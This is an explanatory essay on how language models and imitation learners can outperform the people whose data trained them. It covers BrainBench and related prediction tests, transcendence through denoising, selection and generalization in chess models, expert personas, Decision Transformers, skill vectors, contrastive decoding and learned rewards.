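Tests on scientific results focus on tokens that matter. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases". Human experts and models had to pick the real abstract.

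Instead of asking the models questions, the researchers computed each version's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The 15 models averaged 81.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and every one of them beat the 171 human experts, who averaged 63.4%. Counting only the 20% of answers for which experts reported the most expertise raised the human score to 66.2%.

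The human figure is for the average expert, and a group might do better. Each abstract had about five human answers. If the experts' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote among five of them would have been right about 74% of the time, still less often than the models were.

This is good evidence about pretraining in particular, because base models did better than the chat versions made from them. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the result, so they must have used the background and methods too. However, scientists write the whole abstract after they know the result, so the opening may contain hints that would not have been available before the experiment.

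Another worry is that the models had already seen the abstracts or earlier drafts of them. Luo and colleagues found no sign of memorisation, and the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) provide a stronger check in a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, matched the human experts, and the largest, with 774 million, surpassed them.

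They also trained models on the same papers with all the characters in reverse order. These did about as well on reversed abstracts as the ordinary models did on normal ones. An abstract's difficulty for the models correlated only weakly with its difficulty for the experts (0.13 for the ordinary models and 0.05 for the reversed ones), while the average correlation among the models was 0.69. The models apparently pick up patterns in the literature that people do not rely on, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a good predictor of people need not think like a person. The follow-up reused the original abstracts and human answers, so it is not an independent replication.

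### Recognising a result and writing it

BrainBench gives models both possible answers. Suppose a model assigns the true result a probability of 0.004 and the false one 0.001. It will choose correctly in the test, but if a user asks it to write the results section, it will produce the true result only about once in 250 samples. High accuracy on BrainBench therefore shows that the model's probabilities contain useful knowledge, but it doesn't show how often the model would write the true result unaided.

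*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some questions are multiple-choice, while others ask for a written explanation or a number. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. Models generally did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on numerical ones. Some models beat the experts, but by much less than on BrainBench. The two tests also differ in their subjects and models, so the question format may explain only part of the smaller margin.

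The experts' one clear advantage was knowing when to trust their predictions. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they rated least predictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated an outcome or how confident they said they were. On BrainBench, however, models were right more often when the gap in perplexity was larger. One possible explanation is that a model's probabilities contain information about its reliability that is missing from what it writes about itself.

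Newer models can partly predict the results of machine-learning research. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to machine-learning programs and then predict how each change would affect the program's score. Of the 288 proposals, 269 gave usable results. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five models tested, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.49), but it underestimated large changes. No people took the test, so the results don't show whether the models were better than experts.

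At its lowest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.35. Christiano's second kind of ability would produce this improvement with more reasoning, though the model had learned to reason partly through training after pretraining. Its forecasts could be useful even if it never wrote a correct results section. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that running only the proposal it ranked highest would bring, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best proposal.

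## How a model of many authors can outperform each of them

A model can also outperform the people who wrote its training text, even without using patterns they missed. Because it learns from many people, its answers can combine what different people knew and leave out mistakes that only some of them made. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally and tests it with chess models trained on weak players' games. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways it can happen: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization.

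### Why a faithful copy cannot beat the best author

Suppose k authors answer questions. Author i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x), and each answer has a score r(x, y), such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The author's average score over the questions in a test is:

$$R(f_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y f_i(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\right]$$

In this notation, with f̂ for the trained model, transcendence means:

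$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues begin with an ideal case. The model has unlimited data and can represent any function, and each author is equally likely to have written the answer to any given question. Since the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training text, the model learns an equal mixture of the authors, f̄. If a user samples from it at temperature 1, it cannot transcend them. The proof takes one line:

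$$R(\bar f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} f_i(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

The middle step only changes the order of the sums, and an average is never larger than its largest member. Sampling from the mixture amounts to picking an author at random for each question and taking that person's answer. The model can at best tie with the best author, and only if all the authors are equally good.

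The proposition assumes three conditions, and each way of outperforming the authors removes one. In skill denoising, the user lowers the temperature. In skill selection, some authors write more about a given question than others do. In skill generalization, the test contains questions that nobody in the training text answered.

### Mistakes that cancel

Suppose each author is right half the time and spreads the mistakes evenly over five wrong answers. The right answer then has a probability of 0.5 in the mixture, and each wrong one has 0.1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises the right answer's probability to 0.25/0.30, or 83%. Greedy decoding always picks the right answer. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among the authors, although the right answer only needs more votes than any single wrong one.

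The right answer can be the most probable one even when few authors know it. If ten specialists each know one of ten fields perfectly and guess at random among ten possible answers in the other nine, each scores 19% overall. A model that learns the mixture of their answers gives the right answer to any question a probability of 19%, because one specialist knows it and the other nine sometimes guess it. Each wrong answer has a probability of only 9%, so greedy decoding, which picks the most probable answer, gets every question right.

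When most authors make the same mistake, sampling at a low temperature lowers accuracy because it favors the most common answer. Suppose 60% of authors share one misconception and the other 40% are right. A temperature of 0.5 squares these shares, giving 0.36 and 0.16, and rescales them to sum to 1, so accuracy falls from 40% to 31%.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
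| Right half the time, mistakes spread over five answers | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| Ten specialists who guess outside their field | 19% | 33% | 100% |
| 60% share a misconception | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Denoising works with a single author if that person's mistakes are random, but having several authors helps when each tends to repeat a different mistake. Suppose two authors each answer a question correctly 40% of the time, and the rest of the time each gives their own particular wrong answer. Greedy decoding from a model of either author alone would always be wrong. A model that weights both equally would give the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 30%, so greedy decoding would always be right.

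In these examples, an answer is a single choice. When an answer takes several tokens, a low temperature favors the most likely choice for each token separately, rather than the most likely answer as a whole. Power sampling addresses this weakness.

Abreu and colleagues tested denoising on simulated authors, whose knowledge they could control. They took the structure of a real database, with roughly 54,500 facts about 25,000 people, places and other things, and had a language model invent new names for everything in it so that no pretrained model could already know the facts. Each simulated author believed a fixed share of the facts and a random falsehood in place of each of the rest. A program wrote paragraphs stating what each author believed, and the researchers trained GPT-2 on these paragraphs.

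With 100 authors who each knew 20% of the facts, the trained model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the authors' own, as the proposition predicts. The experiment shows that a real network can carry out the vote when mistakes are independent. Because the researchers made the mistakes independent by design, the experiment does not measure how often people's mistakes are independent.

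### Chess models trained on weak players

Chess games contain real human mistakes, and chess offers an objective measure of skill. The website Lichess rates players on their results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, all called ChessFormer, on Lichess games from 2023. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models received no board, rules or player ratings.

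At a temperature of 0.001, which is nearly greedy decoding, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Neither beat its cap at temperature 1. The model capped at 1500 did not improve on its cap.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers recorded 100 games that the 1000 model played at the low temperature. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the average estimate from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, in some of which the estimate rose by more than 5 percentage points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice also rose, from 22.6% to 29.6%.

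A weak player may choose sensible moves for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder is less common than the good move, so sampling from the model at a low temperature removes these blunders.

This account is simplified. Few positions after the opening occur twice, even in a very large collection of games, so most of these votes never took place. The model must use similar positions to estimate what players would do. It also writes moves one character at a time, so each vote is on a character rather than a whole move.

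The ratings are also indirect, because no people played against ChessFormer. The researchers had three levels of Stockfish play bots with known Lichess ratings, and then each ChessFormer played 100 games against each level. This method adds uncertainty, but it is unlikely to account for the 1000 model's gain of 450 points or more.

### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training games were less diverse. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To check this, they took a million games from each training set and used entropy to measure how much players' moves varied in the same position. The moves varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500.

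This is weak support because the researchers could only measure positions that occurred more than 100 times, which meant openings, the start of the middle game, and endgames. Most positions after move 16 occur only once, and a decisive blunder may well come in one of those. Entropy also measures variation in moves rather than in mistakes, so it falls just as much when players agree on a bad move as when they agree on a good one.

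Another possible explanation is that a network of this size that never sees the board cannot play much better than 1500, whatever games it learns from. None of the three models got clearly past that rating. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes a different model with almost the same name, reports that model size has several times more effect on predicting strong players' moves than weak players'. A small network would therefore have the most trouble with the 1500 games. Training a much larger network on the same three sets would help decide between the explanations.

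Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests outside chess. In an artificial classification task with five simulated experts, the trained model beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. In the second test, several language models with up to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This shows that denoising can help with ordinary language. It does not demonstrate transcendence, because the researchers did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

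A rating of 1500 is far from superhuman. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) puts the average Lichess rating at 1525, so ChessFormer went from imitating below-average players to playing about as well as an average one. A vote among weak players can only choose a move that some of them would have made. Zhang and colleagues write that denoising is no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond a human expert's abilities.

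### Mistakes that players share

The effect had already appeared in Maia, an older family of chess models. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine of them, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Each model plays the move it considers most likely for a human, without searching through the moves that might follow.

*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that every Maia model plays above the level of the games it learned from. It compares playing the 1100 model to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The Maia Chess code repository likewise attributes the extra strength to the models playing the "average move", though "most common move" would be more accurate.

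*Otter* (2026), a later imitation model, shows the same tendency. It predicts what players at a given level will do, and its top choice is often a sensible move when the real player blundered. The paper attributes this to the small weight of rare blunders in the loss. But a model that minimised the loss would give each blunder its true probability, so the blunders disappear only when someone takes the single most likely move.

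How much Maia gains is uncertain. The Lichess page for the bot running the 1100 model showed a rating of 1510 in rapid games, about 400 points above the rating of its training games. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, found a smaller gain in blitz, a faster form of chess. They used the Maia model closest to each opponent's rating, and it performed at 1251 against players rated about 1100. The two figures are hard to compare because Lichess keeps separate ratings for each speed and the opponents were different.

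The moves also suggest a modest gain. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how well each Maia predicted the moves of players at every level, and most were best at predicting players one rating band above the one they were trained on. The 1100 model did best on players in the 1200s, and the 1500 model on players in the 1700s.

The gain is limited partly because many mistakes are not random. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, reports that each Maia model was best at predicting players near its own level. Even when a player made a terrible move, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicted that exact move more than a quarter of the time. If weak players simply made good moves mixed with random blunders, as the developers had thought possible, nobody could have trained a model to predict 1100-rated players in particular.

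These errors are shared misconceptions, so a majority vote doesn't remove them. Anderson and colleagues show a chess position with a tempting but bad pawn move, which the models predict players will stop making at a rating of about 1500. The models trained on weaker players would make this mistake every time, but a real player at that level might sometimes avoid it.

Imitating strong players is harder. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained a larger model, Allie, on 91 million blitz games, with both players' ratings included in its context. When they set it to play at its opponent's level and sampled at temperature 1, its performance rating was 1134 against players rated about 1100. This is close to the strength of the players it imitated, as the mixture proposition predicts for an accurate copy.

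The researchers also set Allie to play like someone rated 2500 and always took its top choice (greedy decoding). It performed at only 2260 against players rated about 2500, well below the people it was supposed to imitate. When they added a search that looked at an average of 50 possible continuations per move and used Allie's own predictions of who would win, it performed at 2528. Allie had apparently learned enough from human games to judge positions well, but it could not reproduce the calculation behind a strong player's move in one step, and a vote does not supply that calculation either.

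### Authors who write about what they know

Skill selection works without a low temperature. Suppose two specialists are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test divided equally between the fields, each averages 60%. If each specialist writes 90% of the text in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that matches the text at temperature 1 is right 84% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3).

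This is possible because the authors are no longer equally likely to have answered every question. The proof of the mixture proposition now weights author i by g(i | x), the probability that author i wrote a given text about question x, instead of by the fixed 1/k. The model's score is then no longer a simple average of the authors' overall scores, because each author has more weight on some questions than on others.

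For two authors a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampled at temperature 1 can transcend them only if:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

Here rₓ(f) is an author's expected score on question x. For the condition to hold, the author who is better on a question must, on balance, also write more about it. For the two specialists, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in each field. If both wrote equally often about everything, the second bracket would always be zero and the model could not beat both of them, consistent with the original proposition.

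The condition is necessary but not sufficient for transcendence. Each author must also be better than the other in one of the fields. Suppose author a is right 90% of the time in both fields, b is right 30% of the time in both, and a writes 90% of the text. The product is again 0.48 and the model again scores 84%, but the best author now scores 90%.

People who write about a subject on the web often know more about it than others do. Cunningham points out that this is why a language model can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. But the model will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. When he asked GPT-4 in October 2023 for the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts. He expects similar trouble with conspiracy theories and partisan politics, where the people who write the most may be the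 least accurate. If the specialists in the example wrote only 10% of the text in their own fields, the model would score 36%, worse than either of them.

Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their invented facts into 5,000 topics and giving each simulated author different expertise. A setting called α controlled how closely authors kept to what they knew. At α = 1, authors never wrote about topics they knew nothing about, while at α = 0.8 they stated a fifth of the facts in such topics and got them wrong. The model's accuracy rose with α. With enough authors, it became nearly perfect even though each author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The false beliefs came from the same kind of substitution as in the denoising experiment, so this result may also be partly due to mistakes cancelling out.

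### Questions whose halves different authors knew

Skill generalization covers questions that none of the authors could answer, whereas in skill selection at least one author knows the answer to each question. Suppose one author names a film's screenwriter, and another lists that person among the winners of an award. Neither knows that the film's screenwriter won the award, but someone who had read both texts could work it out.

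Cunningham gives a small mathematical model of this, which hotel prices can illustrate. One guest knows that a front room costs 100 in summer and 80 in winter. Another knows that in summer a front room costs 100 and a back room 90. Neither can tell what a back room costs in winter. A model trained on what both wrote can start from 100, subtract 20 for winter and 10 for the back room, and predict 70. As with the two blood-pressure drugs, this prediction is correct only if the two effects add together.

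He also cites a test in which GPT-3 did fairly well in Catalan, although Catalan made up only about 0.02% of its training text. He infers that the model can answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. The test doesn't show this directly, since Catalan speakers also know much that nobody has written in Catalan, but it suggests that the model used knowledge from text in other languages.

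The loss does not determine a model's answers to such questions, but Abreu and colleagues argue that a preference for simple solutions could lead a network to the right ones. Some two-step facts appear in the training text because one author knew both halves. A network could store each of these facts separately, or store only single facts and look up two in a row. The second method also works when the halves came from different authors.

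In one analysis, looking up two facts in a row becomes simpler than memorizing each two-step fact once the two-step facts in training outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which reflects the added complexity of chaining lookups. Two-step facts can outnumber single facts because each single fact can combine with several others. If three films share a screenwriter and the text records four facts about her, these seven single facts give twelve two-step facts.

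To test this, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on text from simulated authors who each knew one topic and made no mistakes. The text contained individual facts and up to 80,000 two-step facts, each combining two facts from the same author's topic. The test questions combined facts from different topics, so no single author could answer them.

The model learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these two-step questions correctly when it had to answer immediately. Ignoring the first half of the question and giving the most common answer to the second half, such as the most common award in the film question, gets 20% right. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. Preliminary tests suggested that a larger model would help little.

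So the model combined knowledge from different authors, but unreliably. The simplicity argument does not explain this result well. The 80,000 two-step facts outnumbered the 54,500 single ones, so unless chaining added a great deal of complexity, the simplest solution would have been to chain the facts every time. A network that did this should have answered nearly all the questions.

Rewording the single facts in several ways raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-step facts made no difference. Training the model to write down the intermediate answer first, such as the screenwriter's name, raised accuracy to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues observe that this turns skill generalization into skill selection, because some author knew the answer to each step. The model already had both facts in its weights, and much of its difficulty was in combining them without writing down the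 intermediate answer.

Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover *skill discovery*. In all three of their experiments, each fact the model needed was known to at least one author, so none tests whether a model can find a fact that nobody knew.

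## Asking a model for better work than its training text contains

With skill denoising, a model gives answers that at least some of its sources would have given. Sutskever argued that a model could also give answers beyond those of any of its sources. In the interview with Patel, he suggested asking a good enough network what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the network would get that person's insight, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that predicting people's words well requires working out the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind them, and that a model that had done this could guess how someone with far greater mental ability would act. He thought this should be possible "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

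This is extrapolation of quality, and it depends on three premises:

1. To predict text, a model learns how an author's qualities shape what they write.
2. That relation continues past the best author in the training text.
3. A prompt can make the model write like an author beyond that point.

Chess provides good evidence that models learn how skill shapes text. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. He then trained a simple classifier on the larger model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The classifier distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same method reached only 69.3% on a network of the same size with random weights. The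 model had apparently learned to estimate skill because this helps to predict the next move.

The relation is less certain to continue past the best author. Two models can make the same predictions for every real author but different predictions for a better one. The relation may also change as skill increases. Suppose chess players improve from a rating of 1000 to 1500 mainly by blundering less, and from 2000 to 2500 mainly by calculating further ahead. A model trained only on the weaker group's games could extend the trend to a player who never blunders, but it would have no examples of deep calculation.

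A model may also represent a level of skill that it cannot reach. For example, the chess model Allie played well below the strong players it was set to imitate.

### An ordinary author's idea of genius

The main objection to Sutskever's argument is that a model which predicts text accurately will respond to a request for genius with an ordinary author's idea of genius. This is because ordinary people wrote most of the text presented as the work of a genius, such as the speeches of brilliant characters in novels.

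Suppose a collection contains a million proofs, 100 of them by outstanding mathematicians. Two of those 100 begin with a line saying that a genius wrote them, and so do 1,000 of the other proofs, whose authors were joking, boasting or writing fiction. After such a line, an accurate predictor should produce an outstanding proof about once in 500 attempts. That is 20 times as often as without the line, but nearly all of its proofs would still only sound like a genius's work.

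The problem is worse if the user asks for someone more capable than any real person, because every matching text was written by a less capable person imitating one. Science fiction has many superintelligent characters, and a model that predicts text better would reproduce them more faithfully, including the limits of the people who invented them.

A user can get better work from a model by including evidence of quality that is hard to fake in the prompt, such as a journal's heading or the first half of an excellent proof. But evidence taken from real authors can at most lead the model to write as well as the best of them. To get better work than that, the user would have to write an opening that none of those authors could have written.

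### Where Venus will be and where it was

The objection is weaker for text whose content the author did not choose. Cunningham compares two prompts. One asks where Venus will be on June 16th. The other begins a record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", and leaves the position blank.

Suppose the training text contains many astronomical observations, and they follow a cycle no astronomer has noticed. When a prompt asks an astronomer where a planet will be on a given night, the model should predict the astronomer's forecast, including the errors of the astronomer's theory. When the prompt is the start of an observation record for that night, the model should predict where an observer saw the planet, which doesn't depend on anyone's theory. A model that had learned the cycle would lower its loss by using it to predict such records. It should therefore give two different positions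 for the same night, and the one in the record should be more accurate.

If a user asked this model whether the observations followed a pattern, it should answer, as a scientist would, that there is no known pattern. But the user could have it continue records for many different dates and look for the cycle in the results. The user would then learn something from the model that no author had ever stated.

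Cunningham presents this as a hypothetical and knows of no clear case in which a language model beat people in this way. The nearest older evidence he gives is research from the 1950s in which simple statistical models, using only a few cues, made better clinical judgements than experts. BrainBench, where models beat neuroscientists at recognising real results, is closer to the hypothetical.

The method has limits even if it works. Observers make mistakes, and a good predictor would reproduce the systematic ones. The method also helps only with facts that people record. A user can prompt the model with the start of a record of an observation nobody has made yet, but if the prompt announces a proof of an open problem, the model would tend to produce a flawed proof like those people have announced before.

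### Do expert personas improve accuracy?

Many users tell a model that it is an expert, a modest version of Sutskever's prompt. In tests from 2025 and 2026, this had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of persona, an expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Narrow personas written for each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, gave significant gains on average. But irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, often lowered accuracy, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

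Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. But the personas improved tone and formatting in several kinds of writing.

Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, also used MMLU and found that the effect depended on the model's size. These are their results for one family of models with personas in English:

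| Model | No persona | Expert persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1% | 85.6% |

Larger models may make better use of a persona, but even the largest gained only 1.5 points.

On open-ended questions, personas changed the style of the answers more than their accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5. When a program chose a suitable expert role for each question, the average grade for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy was 4.05 without a role and 4.01 with one. As the objection predicts, the model sounded more like an expert, but its answers were not more accurate.

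These tests are still weak evidence against Sutskever's claim. Nearly all the models had been through instruction tuning, which already steers them towards good answers, so a persona has less to add. The prompts also told models to answer as the kind of expert who already exists, so even a large gain would not have shown that a model can go beyond its best sources.

### Asking for a higher score

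Training a model on measured scores avoids the problem of text falsely labelled as expert work, because a player cannot choose the score that a game records. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained such models on recordings of video games and simulated robots. Before each action in a recording, the model receives the total reward still to come in that run, and it learns to predict the action. To use the trained model, someone chooses a target score. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 10 points, the program lowers the target to 90 before the model predicts the next action.

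In one test, the player had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. The model trained on 10,000 runs of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. When asked for a success, it succeeded 94.6% of the time. But a model trained to imitate only the successful runs did about as well, at 95.1%, so asking for a success had about the same effect as discarding the failed runs.

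Results on the simulated robots were similar. On a scale where 100 is an expert's performance, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. Imitating the best tenth of the data gave 56.7, and imitating all of it gave 39.5.

Chen and colleagues also asked the model for scores higher than any in its training data, and report that this sometimes worked on Atari games such as Seaquest. The model's usual Seaquest score was only 2.5, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional player gets 100. The data were recordings of a computer player still in training, so the model could beat the recorded scores without playing well by human standards.

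According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), later researchers usually set the target above the highest theoretically possible score. No run can meet such a target, so they use it only to prompt the model to do as well as it can.

The method has particular trouble with *stitching*, which means joining the good parts of different runs. Suppose one recorded run starts well and ends badly, and another starts badly and ends well. Combining the good start with the good ending would score higher than either run, but neither recording begins with a target that high. Chen and colleagues did train a model only on random walks through a small graph and get it to find shortest paths. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the "central limitation" of Decision Transformers.

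### Adding skill to a model's activations

Researchers can also bypass the prompt and change a model's activations directly. Karvonen averaged his chess models' activations over 2,000 games by highly rated players, did the same for 2,000 games by low-rated players, and subtracted the second average from the first. He then added a multiple of this difference, the *skill vector*, to the activations while the model played. To measure the effect, he had the models play 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, which he puts at a rating of about 1300. Draws count as half a win:

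| Larger model's win rate | Normal start | After 20 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69.6% | 16.7% |
| Skill vector added | 72.3% | 43.2% |
| Skill vector subtracted | 11.9% | 5.9% |

By the usual rating formula, adding the vector raised the model's rating by about 20 points in games from the normal start and about 230 points in games that began with random moves. Karvonen suggests that random opening moves make the model predict a game between weak players. His classifier supports this, as it labelled 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The vector restored much of the ability that the random moves had suppressed.

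This is good evidence that a model can play below its ability because of what its context implies about the author, but it does not show that the model can play better than the games it was trained on. Those games had an average rating of 1690, and a win rate of 72.3% against a 1300-rated opponent corresponds to a rating of about 1470. Karvonen suggests that the gain from the normal start may be small because the average training game was already above the model's level.

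### Amplifying the difference between two models

A direction of quality can also come from comparing two models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones. If an option becomes more likely as models improve, a program can favour it even more strongly than the large model does. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the new probability of a token w as:

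$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \;\propto\; p_{\text{strong}}(w)\left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(w)}{p_{\text{weak}}(w)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. β sets how far to go beyond the strong model, and a β of 0 leaves its probabilities unchanged. In the Australian example, a β of 1 gives:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
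| Strong model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

For "Canberra", the program squares 0.5 and divides by 0.3 to get 0.83. The other two words get 0.18 and 0.20. Dividing each of the three figures by their sum, 1.21, gives the last row. The strong model rated "Sydney" higher than "Melbourne", but "Sydney" ends up lower because the weak model favored it over "Melbourne" even more strongly.

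Unlike a low temperature, this method can change which answer is most likely. Suppose the strong model gives "Canberra" 0.4, "Sydney" 0.5 and "Melbourne" 0.1, and the weak model gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Greedy decoding from the strong model would choose "Sydney". Contrastive decoding raises "Canberra" to 0.64, which makes it the most likely answer. The method can therefore correct a misconception that most of the sources share, if the strong model has learned it less thoroughly than the weak one.

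A model that predicts text better is not always more truthful, since even a perfect predictor would reproduce the errors of the people who wrote its training text. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) proved in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* that contrastive decoding amounts to a linear extrapolation towards the next-token scores of a huge hypothetical model. The method therefore helps when the weak model's errors come from poor prediction, but it brings the output closer to what those people would write, and goes beyond that only if it extrapolates past the hypothetical model's scores.

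The ratio can also mislead. In an example from Li and colleagues, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion. The small model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower, so the token scored higher than any sensible word. They therefore consider only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the large model's most likely token. Chang and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that the method can miss an obvious answer because the small model also gives it a high probability.

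O'Brien and Lewis tested the method on base models, using a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the strong model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the weak one. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was 51.0% without extrapolation, 57.7% with a little (β = 0.25) and 44.6% with more (β = 1). Taking the most common answer among 20 ordinary samples reached 68.0%, and combining the two methods reached 74.0%.

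Contrastive decoding did not help on the harder problems in MATH, where accuracy was 10.6% without it and 10.3% with it. O'Brien and Lewis conjecture that the method amplifies what the strong model has learned better than the weak one, so it cannot help with problems far beyond both models. It also slightly reduced accuracy on questions of pure factual recall. On GSM8K, it made the model more reliable at problems that the people who wrote them could already solve.

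### Learning what makes one attempt better than another

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. Cunningham calls this tacit knowledge, and argues that a model that has learned people's judgements could search for the work they would rate highest. Brown, Goo and colleagues applied a similar idea to simulated robots and Atari games in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019).

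Their method starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Suppose three robots walk 10, 20 and 30 metres. A machine that imitates all of them has no reason to go further than 30. But a machine that works out from the ranking that distance is what counts can try to walk 40. Brown and colleagues train a network to give a reward r(s) to each state s of the game, such as a few frames of video, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. For two demonstrations τᵢ and τⱼ, the network's probability that τⱼ is better is:

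$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} r(s)}$$

Training raises this probability whenever the ranking places τⱼ higher. A second network then learns to play by reinforcement learning, using the learned reward instead of the game's score.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers used 12 demonstrations by a computer player at early stages of its training. They hid the score on the screen from the reward network. Their method beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. Some of the results were:

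| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

The imitation method did worse than the average demonstration in all eight games.

The player sometimes scored well even when the learned reward did not match the aim of the game. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones. In Q*bert, it predicted the real score poorly beyond the demonstrations, but the player happened on a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge. No demonstration showed this method. In Hero, the player trained on the learned reward never scored.

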